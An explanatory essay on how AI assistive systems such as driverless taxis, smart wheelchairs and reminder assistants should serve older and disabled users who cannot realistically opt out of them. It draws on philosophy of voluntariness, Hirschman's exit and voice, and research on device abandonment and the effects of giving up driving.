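# Aligning AI for users who cannot realistically opt out of it

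## People who use AI because they have lost an ability

Some people use an AI system because age, illness or injury took away an ability, such as driving, walking, feeding themselves or keeping track of their medicines. For them, giving up the system often means giving up the activity. How these systems should behave is a question of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. The question draws on older debates about disability, ageing and care.

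Joan Petrie, an invented example, is an 81-year-old retired school bookkeeper who lives alone in Phoenix, Arizona. Her sight is failing, and two years ago she stopped driving permanently, which researchers call driving cessation. She also has mild cognitive impairment, which means her memory and planning have declined more than normal ageing explains, but she does not have dementia and still runs her own household. She can walk from the kerb to a door with a stick, but for longer distances she uses a powered wheelchair with sensors that brake it before a collision. Driverless taxis take her to the clinic and to choir practice. A conversational assistant on her phone and kitchen speaker reminds her to take her blood-pressure tablets and answers her questions about them. Her son Martin, who lives in Denver, set it up.

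Joan is a dependent user, meaning someone who uses a system because they have lost an ability and who would have to give up an activity if they stopped using it. "Dependent" does not imply addiction here. She uses assistive technology, which is any device or software that helps a person do something an impairment makes hard or impossible. Her stick is assistive technology, and so is the driverless taxi when she rides in it, though not when a commuter without an impairment does. Crowther and McGregor (2022), in *A Digital Cage is Still a Cage*, a report on technology in social care, note that developers did not design smart assistants specifically for care. Older people and their families still use them for it.

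### What the machines do and what they leave to the user

Engineers use levels of automation to describe how much of a task a machine takes over. The usual scale for cars, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from 0, where a human does everything, to 5, where the car can drive anywhere in any conditions. Driverless taxis are at level 4, which means they do all the driving without needing a human ready to take the wheel, but only within a set area and in suitable conditions.

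That scale is of little use for a wheelchair or a talking assistant. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) sets out a finer breakdown that goes back to Donald Norman and Michael Lewis. A person using a machine sets a goal, forms an intention, plans an action, carries it out, perceives the result, interprets it and judges it against the goal. A machine can take over any of these steps. An email filter takes over the last three by assessing messages before the user sees them. A price-comparison service takes over every step except setting the goal and forming the intention. Other machines learn from the user's past behaviour and form the intention too.

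**Driverless rides.** The passenger chooses the destination and the car does nearly everything else. The main example is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which operates in 14 cities according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Its newest vehicle has 13 cameras, six radar units and four lidars, which measure distance with laser light, by EVwire's count. Software combines their readings with a detailed 3D map and picks the route and every manoeuvre. The rider can change the destination, have the car pull over or cancel the trip, according to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*. The rider can also adjust the seat, windows and screen settings, but all other controls are off-limits, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. The cabin's voice assistant can request that the car pull over but can't otherwise control its movement or route, Android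 Authority reported.

People still help Waymo's cars remotely. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from the state regulator's data for July to September 2026 that remote staff stepped in about four times for every 100 rides. Waymo also decides when the service is available. It may suspend rides for bad weather, safety, an app fault or a public health problem, and in 2026 it kept its cars off California's freeways for more than two months.

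Joan can use the driverless cars because she can walk with a stick, but a passenger who cannot leave her wheelchair can't. Waymo offers such riders vans with human drivers, according to its *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*. In Phoenix they order one by phoning Waymo's support staff, and in Las Vegas they must call a local cab company themselves. *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that no car yet meets Waymo's specifications and also takes a wheelchair. Electric cars make the problem harder because the batteries under the floor get in the way of a ramp. In August 2026 Kelsey Brickl, who uses a powered wheelchair, petitioned Nevada's transport authority to halt Waymo's expansion there until the company had arranged alternatives. Waymo replied that it would comply with the state's accessibility rules. On days when Joan needs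 her wheelchair at her destination, she must still wait for a human driver.

Few people of her age ride in these cars. Surveys from early 2026 put the share of US adults who have ever done so at 5% (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*) and 7% (Batur and Pendyala, *America meets the self-driving car*). Batur and Pendyala, who surveyed 8,567 people, found that 12.8% of those aged 25 to 44 had ridden in one, compared with 1.1% of those 65 and over. Part of that gap comes from where the cars run and what a ride costs, and part comes from reluctance. In a Marist Poll of July 2025, 51% of Americans aged 60 and over said they were not at all likely to try a self-driving taxi.

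A smart wheelchair is a powered chair with sensors and software that automate part of the driving. *CoNav Chair* (2025) presents one built on shared control, or shared autonomy, in which the user's and the machine's commands combine into one action. For example, a user might push the joystick toward the kitchen while the chair adjusts its path to get around a corner.

Slides by Mandel (2026) describe how a research wheelchair at DFKI, a German institute for AI research, avoids obstacles. Its software maps obstacles using lidars at the front and back and two depth cameras. It then calculates the area the chair is about to pass through from the chair's shape, speed and current command, adding a margin for error in the speed. If something is in that area, the chair steers toward free space, or stops if there is none. The software applies the same check to commands from the person in the seat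 and from the chair's own navigation software.

Similar products are now on sale. According to the maker's press release, carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *QUORRA X5 Makes Its Global Debut at REHACARE International 2026 in Germany* (2026), the QUORRA X5 chair brakes for pedestrians and steps, steers round obstacles and can hold a set speed until the user pulls the joystick back. It also lets an authorised carer mark out a "Safe Zone" in an app and receive an alert when the user leaves it. In December 2026 the Chinese company Cheetah Mobile launched a folding chair with two lidars and assisted steering for 19,800 yuan. According to 凤凰网科技's *傅盛入局AI代步车* (2026), the idea came from an employee with a rare congenital disease, who complained that ordinary chairs bump into things and jam on corners. In the company's own user research, about 70% of wheelchair and scooter users said their main problem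 was awkward handling and getting stuck, and some people went out less because they could not turn a chair in a hotel bathroom. Neither launch included a count of users. There is much less data on how many disabled people use AI systems than there is on use by age.

An older product, LUCI, is a set of sensors that fits onto a user's existing wheelchair. According to New Atlas, it slows the chair to a stop before a collision or a drop, and the user can override the stop from the armrest, which turns the protection off for a while. In Mobility Management (2021), the maker reported a false alarm rate of about 4%. During a false alarm, an experienced user would have to override a stop with nothing in the way.

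A feeding robot is a mechanical arm mounted on a table or wheelchair that brings food to the mouth of someone who cannot lift a spoon. Simple models follow a fixed path and wait for the user to press a switch before each bite. Research models also use a camera to find the food and the mouth, and software to determine how to pick up each piece. The user normally chooses what to eat next and when.

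**Robots and sensors in the home.** Crowther and McGregor list devices ranging from robot vacuum cleaners and companion robots to fall detectors. Some of these take over much more than others. A fall detector may alert the family even if the person who fell doesn't want them to know, while a vacuum cleaner doesn't interfere with its owner's decisions. Crowther and McGregor also warn of systems that could lock the door when someone tries to leave home alone or at an unscheduled time.

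**Conversational and reminder assistants** work mainly from what the user says or types, plus any calendar or sensors she has connected. Older ones only react, so the user must notice that an event matters, choose when the alert should sound and decide what it should contain. London, Razin and colleagues point out in *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults* that setting up the assistant takes the same memory and planning that someone like Joan wants it to make up for. Martin set hers up for her, but not everyone has someone who can do this, and some people who do would find the help intrusive.

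As a remedy, London and colleagues consider an assistant that acts before anyone asks. For health questions, An describes a range of such behavior. At one end, the assistant waits for a request and searches the sources the user names; at the other, it offers information unprompted, selects the sources and puts together the answer. In the studies An reviews, some older people liked unprompted exercise reminders but insisted on a way to turn them off, and people also wanted to be able to cut the power to the device. Checking everything the assistant does would protect Joan too, but London and colleagues note that if she has to audit every reminder, the assistant no longer saves her much effort.

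### Alignment in plain words

Alignment means making an AI system act as the people it serves want and have reason to want, without harming others. Acting as Joan wants means, for example, that the car takes her to the clinic she named. "Have reason to want" covers cases where a person's instruction conflicts with her own aims. Suppose a reminder to take her tablets interrupts the radio, and Joan, annoyed, tells the assistant to stop going on about them. She still wants to avoid the stroke the tablets help prevent. Deleting the reminder for ever would follow her words but fail her, while repeating it every five minutes would ignore what she said. Moving it to the end of the programme and asking whether that suits her would probably respect both her request and her aim. The condition about harming others covers cases such as a child whose ankle is in the way when Joan wants to cross a shop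 quickly.

London and colleagues argue that a system counts as an assistant only if it supports the user's own goals and does not steer her toward someone else's. They also warn that people may gradually limit their plans to what the system does well. Joan, for example, might give up choir because the car always stops on the far side of the church car park, even if no single ride goes wrong.

### Why the usual picture of a customer may not fit

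Ordinary products improve partly because customers compare them and stop using the bad ones. A commuter who dislikes a driverless taxi's sudden braking can drive to work the next day. Joan no longer drives, so she doesn't have that option. *Applications of Self-Driving Vehicles in an Aging Population* (Shu and Woo, 2025) describes the alternatives for older Americans who have stopped driving. As they age, they have fewer friends and relatives who might give them a lift. Public transport is patchy, and extreme heat or cold can keep them from using it. Access to volunteer schemes depends on where they live and what they can afford.

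Disabled people can have trouble getting rides from human drivers. Kelly Mack of Washington, D.C., orders wheelchair-accessible rides knowing that most drivers will cancel, and some drivers have turned Claire Stanley away after seeing her guide dog, according to NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?*. The US Justice Department is suing the ride company Lyft for $53 million on behalf of disabled riders whom drivers turned away (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lyft lawsuit*). Lyft disputes the allegations. People in this position may lack a realistic opt-out from self-driving cars, because giving them up could leave no tolerable way to make the same trips.

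Comparing products is harder for Joan as well. She would have to notice that the service had got worse, remember how it used to be and learn a new app. If she stays because she has no alternative, her rides look the same in the company's figures as those of a passenger who loves the service.

This can be overstated, since many older people turn such systems down and manage, as the Marist figures suggest, and a driverless car adds a choice for people who had few. Scott Young, board chair of a Florida organisation for blind people, said that with Waymo, clients who lose their sight and can no longer drive "get their independence back". He was quoted in Waymo's own blog post, *From the road* (2026), but the gain is easy to believe. It also leads to dependence, because the better a service replaces what Joan lost, the more of her week she plans around it and the more she stands to lose when it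 fails.

### Three questions

If leaving is not much of a safeguard, Joan's protection depends more on how the system behaves while she uses it. That raises three questions. The first is how much control the user should keep. Three in four Americans surveyed by Batur and Pendyala want to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car if something goes wrong, and those who had ridden in one wanted this as much as those who had not. Joan cannot see well enough to drive, so her control has to take some other form, perhaps a say over where the car stops.

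Another question is what should happen when the user and the system disagree. An override request is an instruction that contradicts what the system advises, plans or permits, and current machines handle these requests very differently. A LUCI user can continue despite a warning. A Waymo passenger can end a ride early but cannot make the car take a road that its software has ruled out. Shu and Woo raise the case of a passenger with impaired cognition who may not recognise the danger of a long spell outdoors in a heatwave. They write that researchers have yet to explore whether a car should be able to override its passenger's decision.

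That passenger also raises the question of who, if anyone, may protect users from themselves. In Joan's life, the candidates include her son, her doctor, and the companies that supply her car and chair. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Older Adults and People with Disabilities* (2019) records a workshop on balancing safety and autonomy, so the problem is older than most of these products. Crowther and McGregor took their title from a 2014 judgment in which Lady Hale, of the UK Supreme Court, held that comfortable living arrangements make no difference to whether someone who is closely supervised and may not leave without permission is free. If Joan's chair had a feature like the X5's "Safe Zone" and Martin had carer access, he could set the boundary from Denver, and his phone would alert him whenever she crossed it.

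## What it means to have no realistic way to opt out

A realistic opt-out is a way to stop using a system that leaves the person with a tolerable alternative for the same activity. Joan could delete her driverless taxi app in about a minute, but it is harder to say whether she could manage without it. We can check this for a single activity, such as getting to the clinic, by listing her other ways of getting there and working out how much money, time, effort, pain and reliance on other people each would involve. If she could bear at least one of them week after week, she has a realistic opt-out for that activity.

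Whether she can realistically opt out differs from one part of her life to another. If the clinic runs a minibus that patients must book two days ahead, she could put up with the inconvenience. Choir practice ends at nine in the evening, when no bus runs, and without the taxi her only way home is a lift from a 79-year-old fellow singer who dislikes driving in the dark. She could rely on that lift for a few weeks, but probably not for a whole winter. For her tablets, she could go back to a box that the pharmacist fills every week. In the shopping centre she has no alternative, because she can't see well enough to steer her wheelchair without its sensors.

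Opting out can also become harder because of what other people do. If the other singer gives up driving, Joan loses her lift home. *From abandonment to adoption* (Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo, 2026), an article on technology for blind people and people with low vision, says that insurers often see an abandoned device as a wasted investment and may refuse to fund later ones. Someone who stops using a disappointing navigation aid may therefore lose her chance of getting a better one.

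Whether someone has a realistic alternative depends a lot on how one describes the activity. A supermarket delivery would get Joan her food, but if she goes to the shop to choose her own fruit and talk to the cashier, it would replace only part of what she would lose. Her reasons for going should decide which description counts. Speech devices raise the same difficulty. *Telling tales*, a paper on communication aids for people who have trouble speaking, reports that in practice users tend to rely on paper boards or yes-or-no signals. With these, someone can still answer a question, but telling a story is much harder.

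### Stuck for other reasons

People can find a system hard to leave without having lost an ability. A court can order an offender to wear a tracking tag, and an employer can require warehouse staff to follow a scheduling program. Whoever made these rules could lift them. Joan's situation is different because no rule requires her to take driverless taxis.

Habit and addiction affect what a person wants or can resist. A man who can't stop watching videos at midnight has plenty of other ways to spend the evening but has trouble choosing them. Joan may have no desire to use driverless taxis, or even dislike them, and still ride in them because she wants to sing.

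Banks, hospitals and search engines run AI out of their customers' sight, which lends some support to the claim that nobody can avoid AI any longer. But saying that Joan and a commuter who still drives both have "no opt-out" would hide the fact that only Joan might be stuck at home without it.

### Voluntary choices and adequate options

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti distinguishes being free to do something from doing it voluntarily. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells her two examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Olsaretti counts her as free to leave, since nobody would stop her, but as staying non-voluntarily, because she would die on the way. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by an impassable fence. Olsaretti counts her as staying voluntarily, even though she is not free to leave, because she likes the city and has no wish to go.

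Olsaretti calls a choice non-voluntary when a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. An objective standard, perhaps well-being, determines which alternatives are acceptable. Colburn illustrates why the standard must be objective with the example of a party guest who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink. The guest can't claim, on the basis of that opinion, that he had no choice but to drink it.

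Joan's options look like Daisy's, but her reasons for taking the taxi may differ. If she loves the taxi and would take it even with a tram at her door, she rides voluntarily despite having no realistic opt-out. Colburn adds that beliefs matter. In his example, a bank manager, Hilda, opens the safe at gunpoint without knowing that the gun is empty. She acts non-voluntarily, although she could have refused without harm. Joan would be in a similar position if her church ran a lift scheme that nobody had told her about, and Martin could then widen her choices with one phone call.

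Colburn also says that an alternative is unacceptable only if, on its own merits, it threatens the person with serious damage, more than she could reasonably be expected to bear. The clinic's minibus does not become unacceptable just because the taxi is much nicer. The same limit is sensible for claims that someone cannot opt out.

One part of Colburn's account fits dependent users poorly. He holds that a long-term choice is non-voluntary only if the step the person takes right now is non-voluntary. On this view, an alcoholic's decision to give up drink is voluntary, because one more drink probably won't kill them. By the same reasoning, every ride Joan takes to choir is voluntary, because missing one practice would do her no serious harm. But missing every practice might, so for someone in her position it makes more sense to weigh the loss of the activity than the loss of a single trip.

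In a reply to Colburn, Olsaretti (2008) holds that people can be held responsible for their choices, in the sense of having to bear some of the burdens, only if those choices were voluntary. If Joan rides only because she has no acceptable alternative, the taxi company can't fairly tell her that she accepted the drawbacks by riding. But it doesn't follow that anyone should stop her from riding. In *Voluntariness and Migration*, Ottonelli and Torresi (2023) count people as migrating non-voluntarily when they do so for lack of acceptable alternatives. Closing the border to these people would leave them with even worse options, just as taking away the taxi would for Joan.

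Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics, treated this as a question of autonomy, meaning being part author of one's own life. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three conditions for autonomy: suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Raz imagined a man who falls into a pit and has only trivial choices left. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, supposes that nobody pushed or tricked the man, and concludes that bad luck alone can keep a person from leading life on his own terms. Failing eyesight, for example, can do this.

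Raz's condition concerns a whole life, though, so Joan could have an adequate range of options even if she can't opt out of one system. The taxi adds to her options by taking her to places she couldn't otherwise reach, so it can increase her autonomy in Raz's sense even if she can't realistically give it up.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people respond when a firm or an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. When people leave, the firm loses money, but its managers don't learn what went wrong. Managers can learn that from complaints, but complaining takes effort and requires somebody willing to listen. People who can't leave can only complain, and managers have less reason to listen to them because they can't threaten to leave.

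Joan's impairments also make it harder for her to complain. To report that the car keeps stopping on the far side of the church car park, she has to find the help menu on a screen she can barely read and remember which evenings it happened. She might tell Martin instead, if it comes up.

Hirschman also noticed that exit can weaken voice. The customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the company then stops hearing their complaints. His example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad partly because the shippers most likely to press for improvement had moved their goods to lorries. Something similar could happen to a driverless taxi service if riders who own cars left when it got worse. The company would then hear mostly from riders who could not easily leave, many of whom would have little energy to complain.

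### What continued use shows

Companies often judge a product by how much people use it or by its retention, the share of users still using it after a set time. Developers can tune an AI system to raise those figures. One argument holds that this tuning goes wrong for users who depend on the system.

1. A person's continued use shows that she is satisfied only to the extent that she would have left if she weren't.
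2. A dependent user would often stay even if she were dissatisfied, because leaving would cost her the activity.
3. Her continued use is therefore weak evidence that she is satisfied, or that she consents to how the system behaves.
4. A system tuned on retention or usage data treats continued use as a sign of approval.
5. Such a system will therefore tend to misread dependent users.

Staying with a service is weaker evidence of satisfaction when dissatisfied people are also likely to stay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all riders are satisfied and 98% of satisfied riders stay for the year. If half of dissatisfied commuters also stay, a commuter who is still riding at the end of the year has a 66% chance of being satisfied (0.98 / (0.98 + 0.50)). Among people in Joan's position, 93% of the dissatisfied stay because they have no other way to travel. If Joan is still riding,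 the chance that she is satisfied is 51%, so the company has learned almost nothing about her satisfaction from her year of riding.

Every choice reveals a preference in a thin sense, as a defender of usage data could argue. A contributor to a discussion published by Liberty Fund (2015) points out that even someone who gives in to a threat of violence reveals a preference for giving in over a beating. Joan's rides likewise show that she prefers the taxi to staying at home. A company should take that into account when deciding whether to keep serving Phoenix, but it doesn't help the company decide whether the cars should brake more gently.

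Continued use is even weaker as evidence of consent. Joan might be delighted with her assistant without knowing that it stores recordings of her voice. To consent to that, she would have to know about it and be able to refuse, and her daily use of the assistant doesn't establish either.

How many dissatisfied users would stay depends on the activity. Joan could drop the tablet reminders tomorrow, so keeping them on is some evidence in their favour. She can also use a service less without leaving it. If she still rode to the clinic but no longer to choir, her account would stay open while her monthly rides fell by half. A company that counted rides would notice the drop, but couldn't tell from the count whether she was unhappy with the cars, ill, or waiting for the choir's summer break to end.

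Developers usually have evidence besides continued use, including ratings, complaints and cases where users override the system. Barak Ventura and colleagues propose measuring how many people still use an assistive product after 30, 90 and 365 days, but they would also track errors, completed tasks, satisfaction and quality of life. Measuring continued use makes sense for them because their main concern is people abandoning useful technology. But that measure alone would count it as a success if a blind woman kept using a poor navigation app because no other app covered her city.

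The conclusion therefore holds for systems that developers tune mainly on retention or usage, and it weakens as developers learn more from users directly. The size of the error in practice is still unknown. Barak Ventura and colleagues say that claims about why people abandon AI-based aids are hypotheses that still need testing.

### People who give up their devices

A serious objection to the second premise is that disabled people often give up assistive devices, so those who keep them may be content with them. In the best-known study, Phillips and Zhao (1993) surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities about how they chose, acquired and used their devices. The respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of them. They gave up mobility aids more often than other kinds, and abandonment was most common in the first year and after five years of use.

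Phillips and Zhao found four factors associated with the abandonment of assistive devices: poor device performance, a change in the user's needs or priorities, failure to consider the user's opinion when selecting the device, and ease of getting the device. *Assistive Technology Abandonment* (Petrie, Carmien and Lewis, 2018) reports that change in the user's needs had the strongest association.

Later figures vary a good deal. In a pilot study of 104 users of the Italian health service, *The use and non-use of assistive technology in Italy*, Federici and Borsci (2011) found that 25% were not using their device, and they tied this closely to dissatisfaction with the device and with how the service had assigned it. A larger Italian survey of 749 people found that 17.9% had abandoned their device within seven months, and two in five of those who abandoned it had never used it. In that survey,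 satisfaction with the service did not predict who stopped. Phillips, Renda and McDonald (2024), in *Design and assistive technology*, reviewed 19 articles and estimated abandonment at about 30% within the first year, but warned that the figures are inconsistent. Phillips and Zhao's 29.3% from 1993 was not a first-year figure, so the similar estimate does not confirm it.

Some of the numbers are also older than they appear. Barak Ventura and colleagues describe a 78% abandonment rate for hearing aids as contemporary, but their source is a 2005 edition of a book, and Petrie and colleagues cite the 1996 edition for the same figure. Barak Ventura and colleagues also report an abandonment rate of 17% at three months for aids from one low-vision clinic. They found very little on apps. Software, unlike a walking stick, can change after its owner has got used to it, and in *Employment-Related Assistive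 Technology Needs in Autistic Adults*, some people said they stopped using a tool because updates had made it harder to use.

These studies show that people often stop using assistive devices, but an abandonment rate doesn't show whether they could manage without them. Ro, An and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons in *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke*, interviewing ten people in South Korea twice each about every device they had used since their stroke. All five people who had used a walker had stopped because they could walk better. Others gave up powered scooters because of frequent kerbs, or went without pressure cushions they still wanted because reapplying for support was too much trouble. The participants were recalling events from up to two decades earlier, often with a carer's help, so the reasons are approximate. They still show that a single abandonment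 rate can combine people who no longer needed a device with people who still wanted one.

| What happened | Example | Reported by | Realistic opt-out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The need ended | People walked better and gave up their walkers | Ro and colleagues | No longer needed |
| Something better appeared | Blind people replaced colour detectors with phone apps | Petrie and colleagues | Yes |
| The person found another way | Someone learned to eat with the unaffected hand | Ro and colleagues | Yes |
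| The person does less than before | People rely on paper boards instead of speech devices | *Telling tales* | Partly |
| The supply ended | Someone still needed a standing frame after leaving hospital but could not get one | Ro and colleagues | No |

Ro and colleagues also cite a follow-up of 47 adults after they left a rehabilitation unit. Three months later they were still using 86 of their 128 prescribed devices, and about half of the non-use was because people had recovered. Many people in these studies stopped because they no longer depended on their devices, which rarely happens to someone whose sight is failing.

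The abandonment rates are more often based on devices than on people. Riemer-Reiss and Wacker, in *Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities*, counted 51 abandoned devices among 53 students, but one student may have given up several and kept the one that mattered most. Petrie and colleagues observe that an assistive device often determines whether a person does a task at all. Giving up a device when better ones are available is a different kind of decision from giving up the only one that lets a person leave the house.

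The objection has some force. Poor performance predicted abandonment, so some people do leave products that fail them, and a developer who loses many disabled users in the first few months should treat that as a warning. Early departures may be especially informative, because a new user has not yet arranged her week around the device and may still have her old way of doing things. Once Joan has relied on the taxi for two years, and the friends who used to drive her have got out of the habit, leaving is harder, and the company can infer less from her staying.

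Researchers who survey only current users also miss everyone who stopped using the device. Imagine that 100 people start using a smart wheelchair, 30 give it up because they dislike it, and 60 of the remaining 70 are satisfied. A survey of current users would show 86% satisfaction, though only 60% of those who tried the chair were satisfied. Phillips and Zhao avoided part of this problem by asking people about abandoned devices as well as current ones. But people who become housebound or unwell because they lost a device are less likely to fill in a questionnaire.

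Most accounts of people abandoning their mobility aids come long afterwards, so Petrie and colleagues wanted to catch problems as they arise. They built a phone app that asks users a few short questions seven times a day, and another that lets them report a fault when it happens. If users keep answering, the apps would give researchers a record of the weeks before someone gives up an aid. In 2018 the team had only piloted them.

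### A right to refuse AI

In *Reluctant Republic*, Tudorie (2023) argues that older people have a right to refuse AI and that society must make refusal possible in practice. The negative part of that right, being left alone, is largely undisputed, though Tudorie thinks constant campaigns to get older people online are eroding it. The more controversial positive part would oblige societies to maintain familiar alternatives, such as a person to talk to at the electricity company, or a way to keep one's medical records out of AI systems.

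Tudorie gives three reasons to respect older people's refusal of AI. Older people built the world that new technology is replacing, and what remains of it gives meaning to their lives. They are vulnerable and have little time left to adapt. Keeping some of the old ways going also does no harm to others, unlike refusing a vaccine, which can. Tudorie does not think people who refuse have to prove that their reasons are good. Democracies let the Amish live without much modern technology and let patients turn down treatment their doctors recommend, and an older person who doesn't want AI in her life should get at least as much respect.

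The charity Age UK has called for a legal right to use public services offline, according to Morning Star's *Charity calls for older people to have legal right to access public services offline*. In Age UK's survey of 1,000 people over 60, a third thought life was harder than five years earlier because more services had moved online.

The main reply is that other people have to pay for the alternatives. Tudorie accepts that resources are limited, leaves open whether every refuser should get support, and suggests that the most vulnerable might come first. The examples in *Reluctant Republic* are also fairly cheap. One clerk on a phone line can help dozens of callers a day. But a driver who takes Joan home from choir serves one person for half an hour, and the same money might buy several driverless rides for people who would gladly take them. Wall goes further and denies that there is any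 plausible case for providing everyone with an adequate range of options. But Wall also thinks that a setting that supports autonomy has a conservative side, which conflicts with eagerly welcoming technological change, and this lends some support to Tudorie's complaint.

Both sides have a point, and the balance depends on what already exists. The case for a public duty is strong when a council plans to close a phone line that older residents still use, because the council is withdrawing an opt-out they have, and keeping the line open costs relatively little. The case is weaker when the AI system lets people do something they otherwise could not, because the public would have to create an alternative from scratch. Even so, a modest alternative can help people who never use it. If Phoenix ran a dial-a-ride van on choir nights, Joan might still take the driverless taxi, but she could threaten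 to leave, and the company would learn something about its service from her decision to stay.

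## What people lose when they stop driving

When Joan still had a car, she drove herself to choir and often collected two other singers on the way. After giving it up, she could no longer get to the church and back alone. She also lost control over when and where she went, because each trip came to depend on someone else's timetable or goodwill. And she lost some of her standing as a competent adult, because she now needed lifts instead of giving them.

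A driverless taxi can replace the transport a former driver has lost, but it is less clear how much it does for her control and standing. The answer affects how the service should behave. If former drivers suffer mainly because they can't reach places, a car that takes them there solves most of the problem, and it hardly matters who picks the stopping point. But a car that makes decisions for them could leave much of the harm in place if they suffer because other people now run their days.

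### Which trips disappear

*Sex Differences in Instrumental Activities of Daily Living and Transportation Modes* (Sasaki, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people aged 75 to 80 in Chitose, a Japanese city of about 98,000. It compares 916 current drivers, 238 people who had stopped driving and 281 who had never held a licence. Former drivers still shopped and saw the doctor, but they were much less likely to do things for pleasure or for other people.

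| Share who did this at all | Men who drive | Men who stopped | Women who drive | Women who stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping for necessities | 97% | 86% | 98% | 95% |
| Visiting a doctor or clinic | 93% | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Visiting someone's home | 82% | 51% | 88% | 66% |
| Going out for a hobby | 75% | 40% | 71% | 54% |
| Volunteering | 40% | 14% | 33% | 16% |
| Picking up or dropping off others | 78% | 19% | 78% | 20% |

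Only about 28% of the residents who received the questionnaire returned it. The survey also compares different people at one moment, so it can't show what any of them did before they stopped driving. Lifts seemed to help with the optional trips, which people made more often if they had a relative or acquaintance to drive them. Retired men were less likely than retired women to have someone who could do this (65% against 83%).

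The biggest gap when people stop driving is in picking up and dropping off others. A woman who drives her grandchildren home from school is useful to her family, and a bus pass doesn't let her keep doing it. In *Giving up the keys*, a study of 4,788 Americans aged 65 and over, Curl and colleagues (2013) found that paid work and volunteering declined when people stopped driving. In interviews, former drivers describe grief as well as inconvenience. *Exploring Psychosocial Dynamics Underpinning Driver Identity in an Older Adult Sample* treats driving as part of a person's sense of self, and *Transition from driving to driving-cessation* notes that what the car symbolizes can make the decision to stop hard for both the driver and the family to accept.

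Many people adapt to no longer driving. In *Gender Differences in Attitudes to and Mobility Impacts of Driving Cessation*, Oxley and Charlton surveyed 1,718 drivers and 137 former drivers in Australia. Only 30% of the former drivers went out daily, compared with 68% of the drivers, yet 74% of the former drivers were very or somewhat satisfied with their ability to get to places. Nearly all the former drivers travelled mainly as car passengers.

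*Transportation barriers, loneliness, and depressive/anxiety symptoms in older adults* (Choi and Marti, 2025) reports that, of an estimated 8.3 million older people in the United States who did not drive, about 2 million said transport problems had kept them from seeing friends, worshipping, going to a club or going out for fun in the past month. About 29% of those 2 million felt lonely at least five days a week, compared with 6% of all other older people, and 24% had moderate or severe symptoms of depression or anxiety, compared with 7%.

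Of the non-drivers who reported a problem, 82.6% had lifts from family, friends or paid helpers, almost the same share as among those who reported none. They were also more likely to use taxis and ride-hailing (22.0% against 14.1%). They had some transport, but evidently not enough for the trips they would enjoy. One possible reason is that people ask for a lift to the doctor more readily than for a lift to a concert.

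### Depression, and what an odds ratio means

Chihuri, Mielenz and colleagues (2015), in *Driving Cessation and Health Outcomes in Older Adults*, reviewed 16 studies that compared people who had stopped driving with people who still drove, 12 of which followed people over time. Former drivers generally had worse health, did less, had fewer social contacts and scored lower on cognitive tests. They were also more likely to enter a care home or die during the study. In a pooled analysis of five studies, former drivers had nearly twice the odds of depressive symptoms (odds ratio 1.91, 95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.27).

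This result is an odds ratio, which compares odds rather than risks. The risk is the share of people who have depressive symptoms, while the odds are the number who have them divided by the number who don't. Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, in *Health Goes Downhill When Older Adults Stop Driving*, announced the result as "double the risk" of depressive symptoms, and the review uses similar words.

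Suppose that 15 in 100 drivers have depressive symptoms. Their odds are 15 to 85, or 0.176. Multiplying by 1.91 gives odds of 0.337 for former drivers, and dividing 0.337 by 1.337 gives a risk of 25%, about 1.7 times the risk for drivers. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to risks of 22% and 29%. The odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal when a condition is rare, but depressive symptoms are common enough in old age for the difference to matter.

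One of the five studies, *Changes in driving patterns and worsening depressive symptoms among older adults* (Fonda and colleagues, 2001), gives real counts. It used a large American survey of people aged 70 and over. In the counts that Chihuri and colleagues took from it, 113 of the 330 people who had stopped driving (34%) had depressive symptoms, compared with 888 of the 3,733 drivers (24%). The odds ratio is 1.67, but those who had stopped driving were only 1.44 times as likely to have symptoms.

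The other four studies reported average scores on a depression questionnaire, and Chihuri and colleagues converted these into odds ratios with a standard formula:

log odds ratio = (π / √3) × d

Here *d* is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. In an Australian study, for example, people who had stopped driving averaged 8.52 points and people still driving averaged 6.33. That gap is about half a standard deviation, which converts to an odds ratio of about 2.4. Both averages are well below 16, the usual threshold for possible depression on the full questionnaire. The pooled figure therefore reflects a shift in symptoms more than the number of people who became ill. It is also based on only 554 people who had stopped driving, 330 of them from Fonda's study.

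*Driving Cessation Is Associated With Poorer Mental Health* (Stinchcombe, Marchese and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,415 former drivers with 44,694 current drivers in the first round of the Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging, which enrolled people aged 45 to 85. The odds of depression were 2.48 times as high among former drivers (95% interval 2.21 to 2.79). If 15% of current drivers had depression, that would mean about 30% of former drivers did.

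The Canadian team had already adjusted for age, sex, self-rated physical health, social support and participation in the community. If stopping makes people unhappy because they get out less, adjusting for participation removes part of the harm the researchers want to measure. The remaining unhappiness must come from something else, such as lost control, lost standing or an illness that the questionnaire missed.

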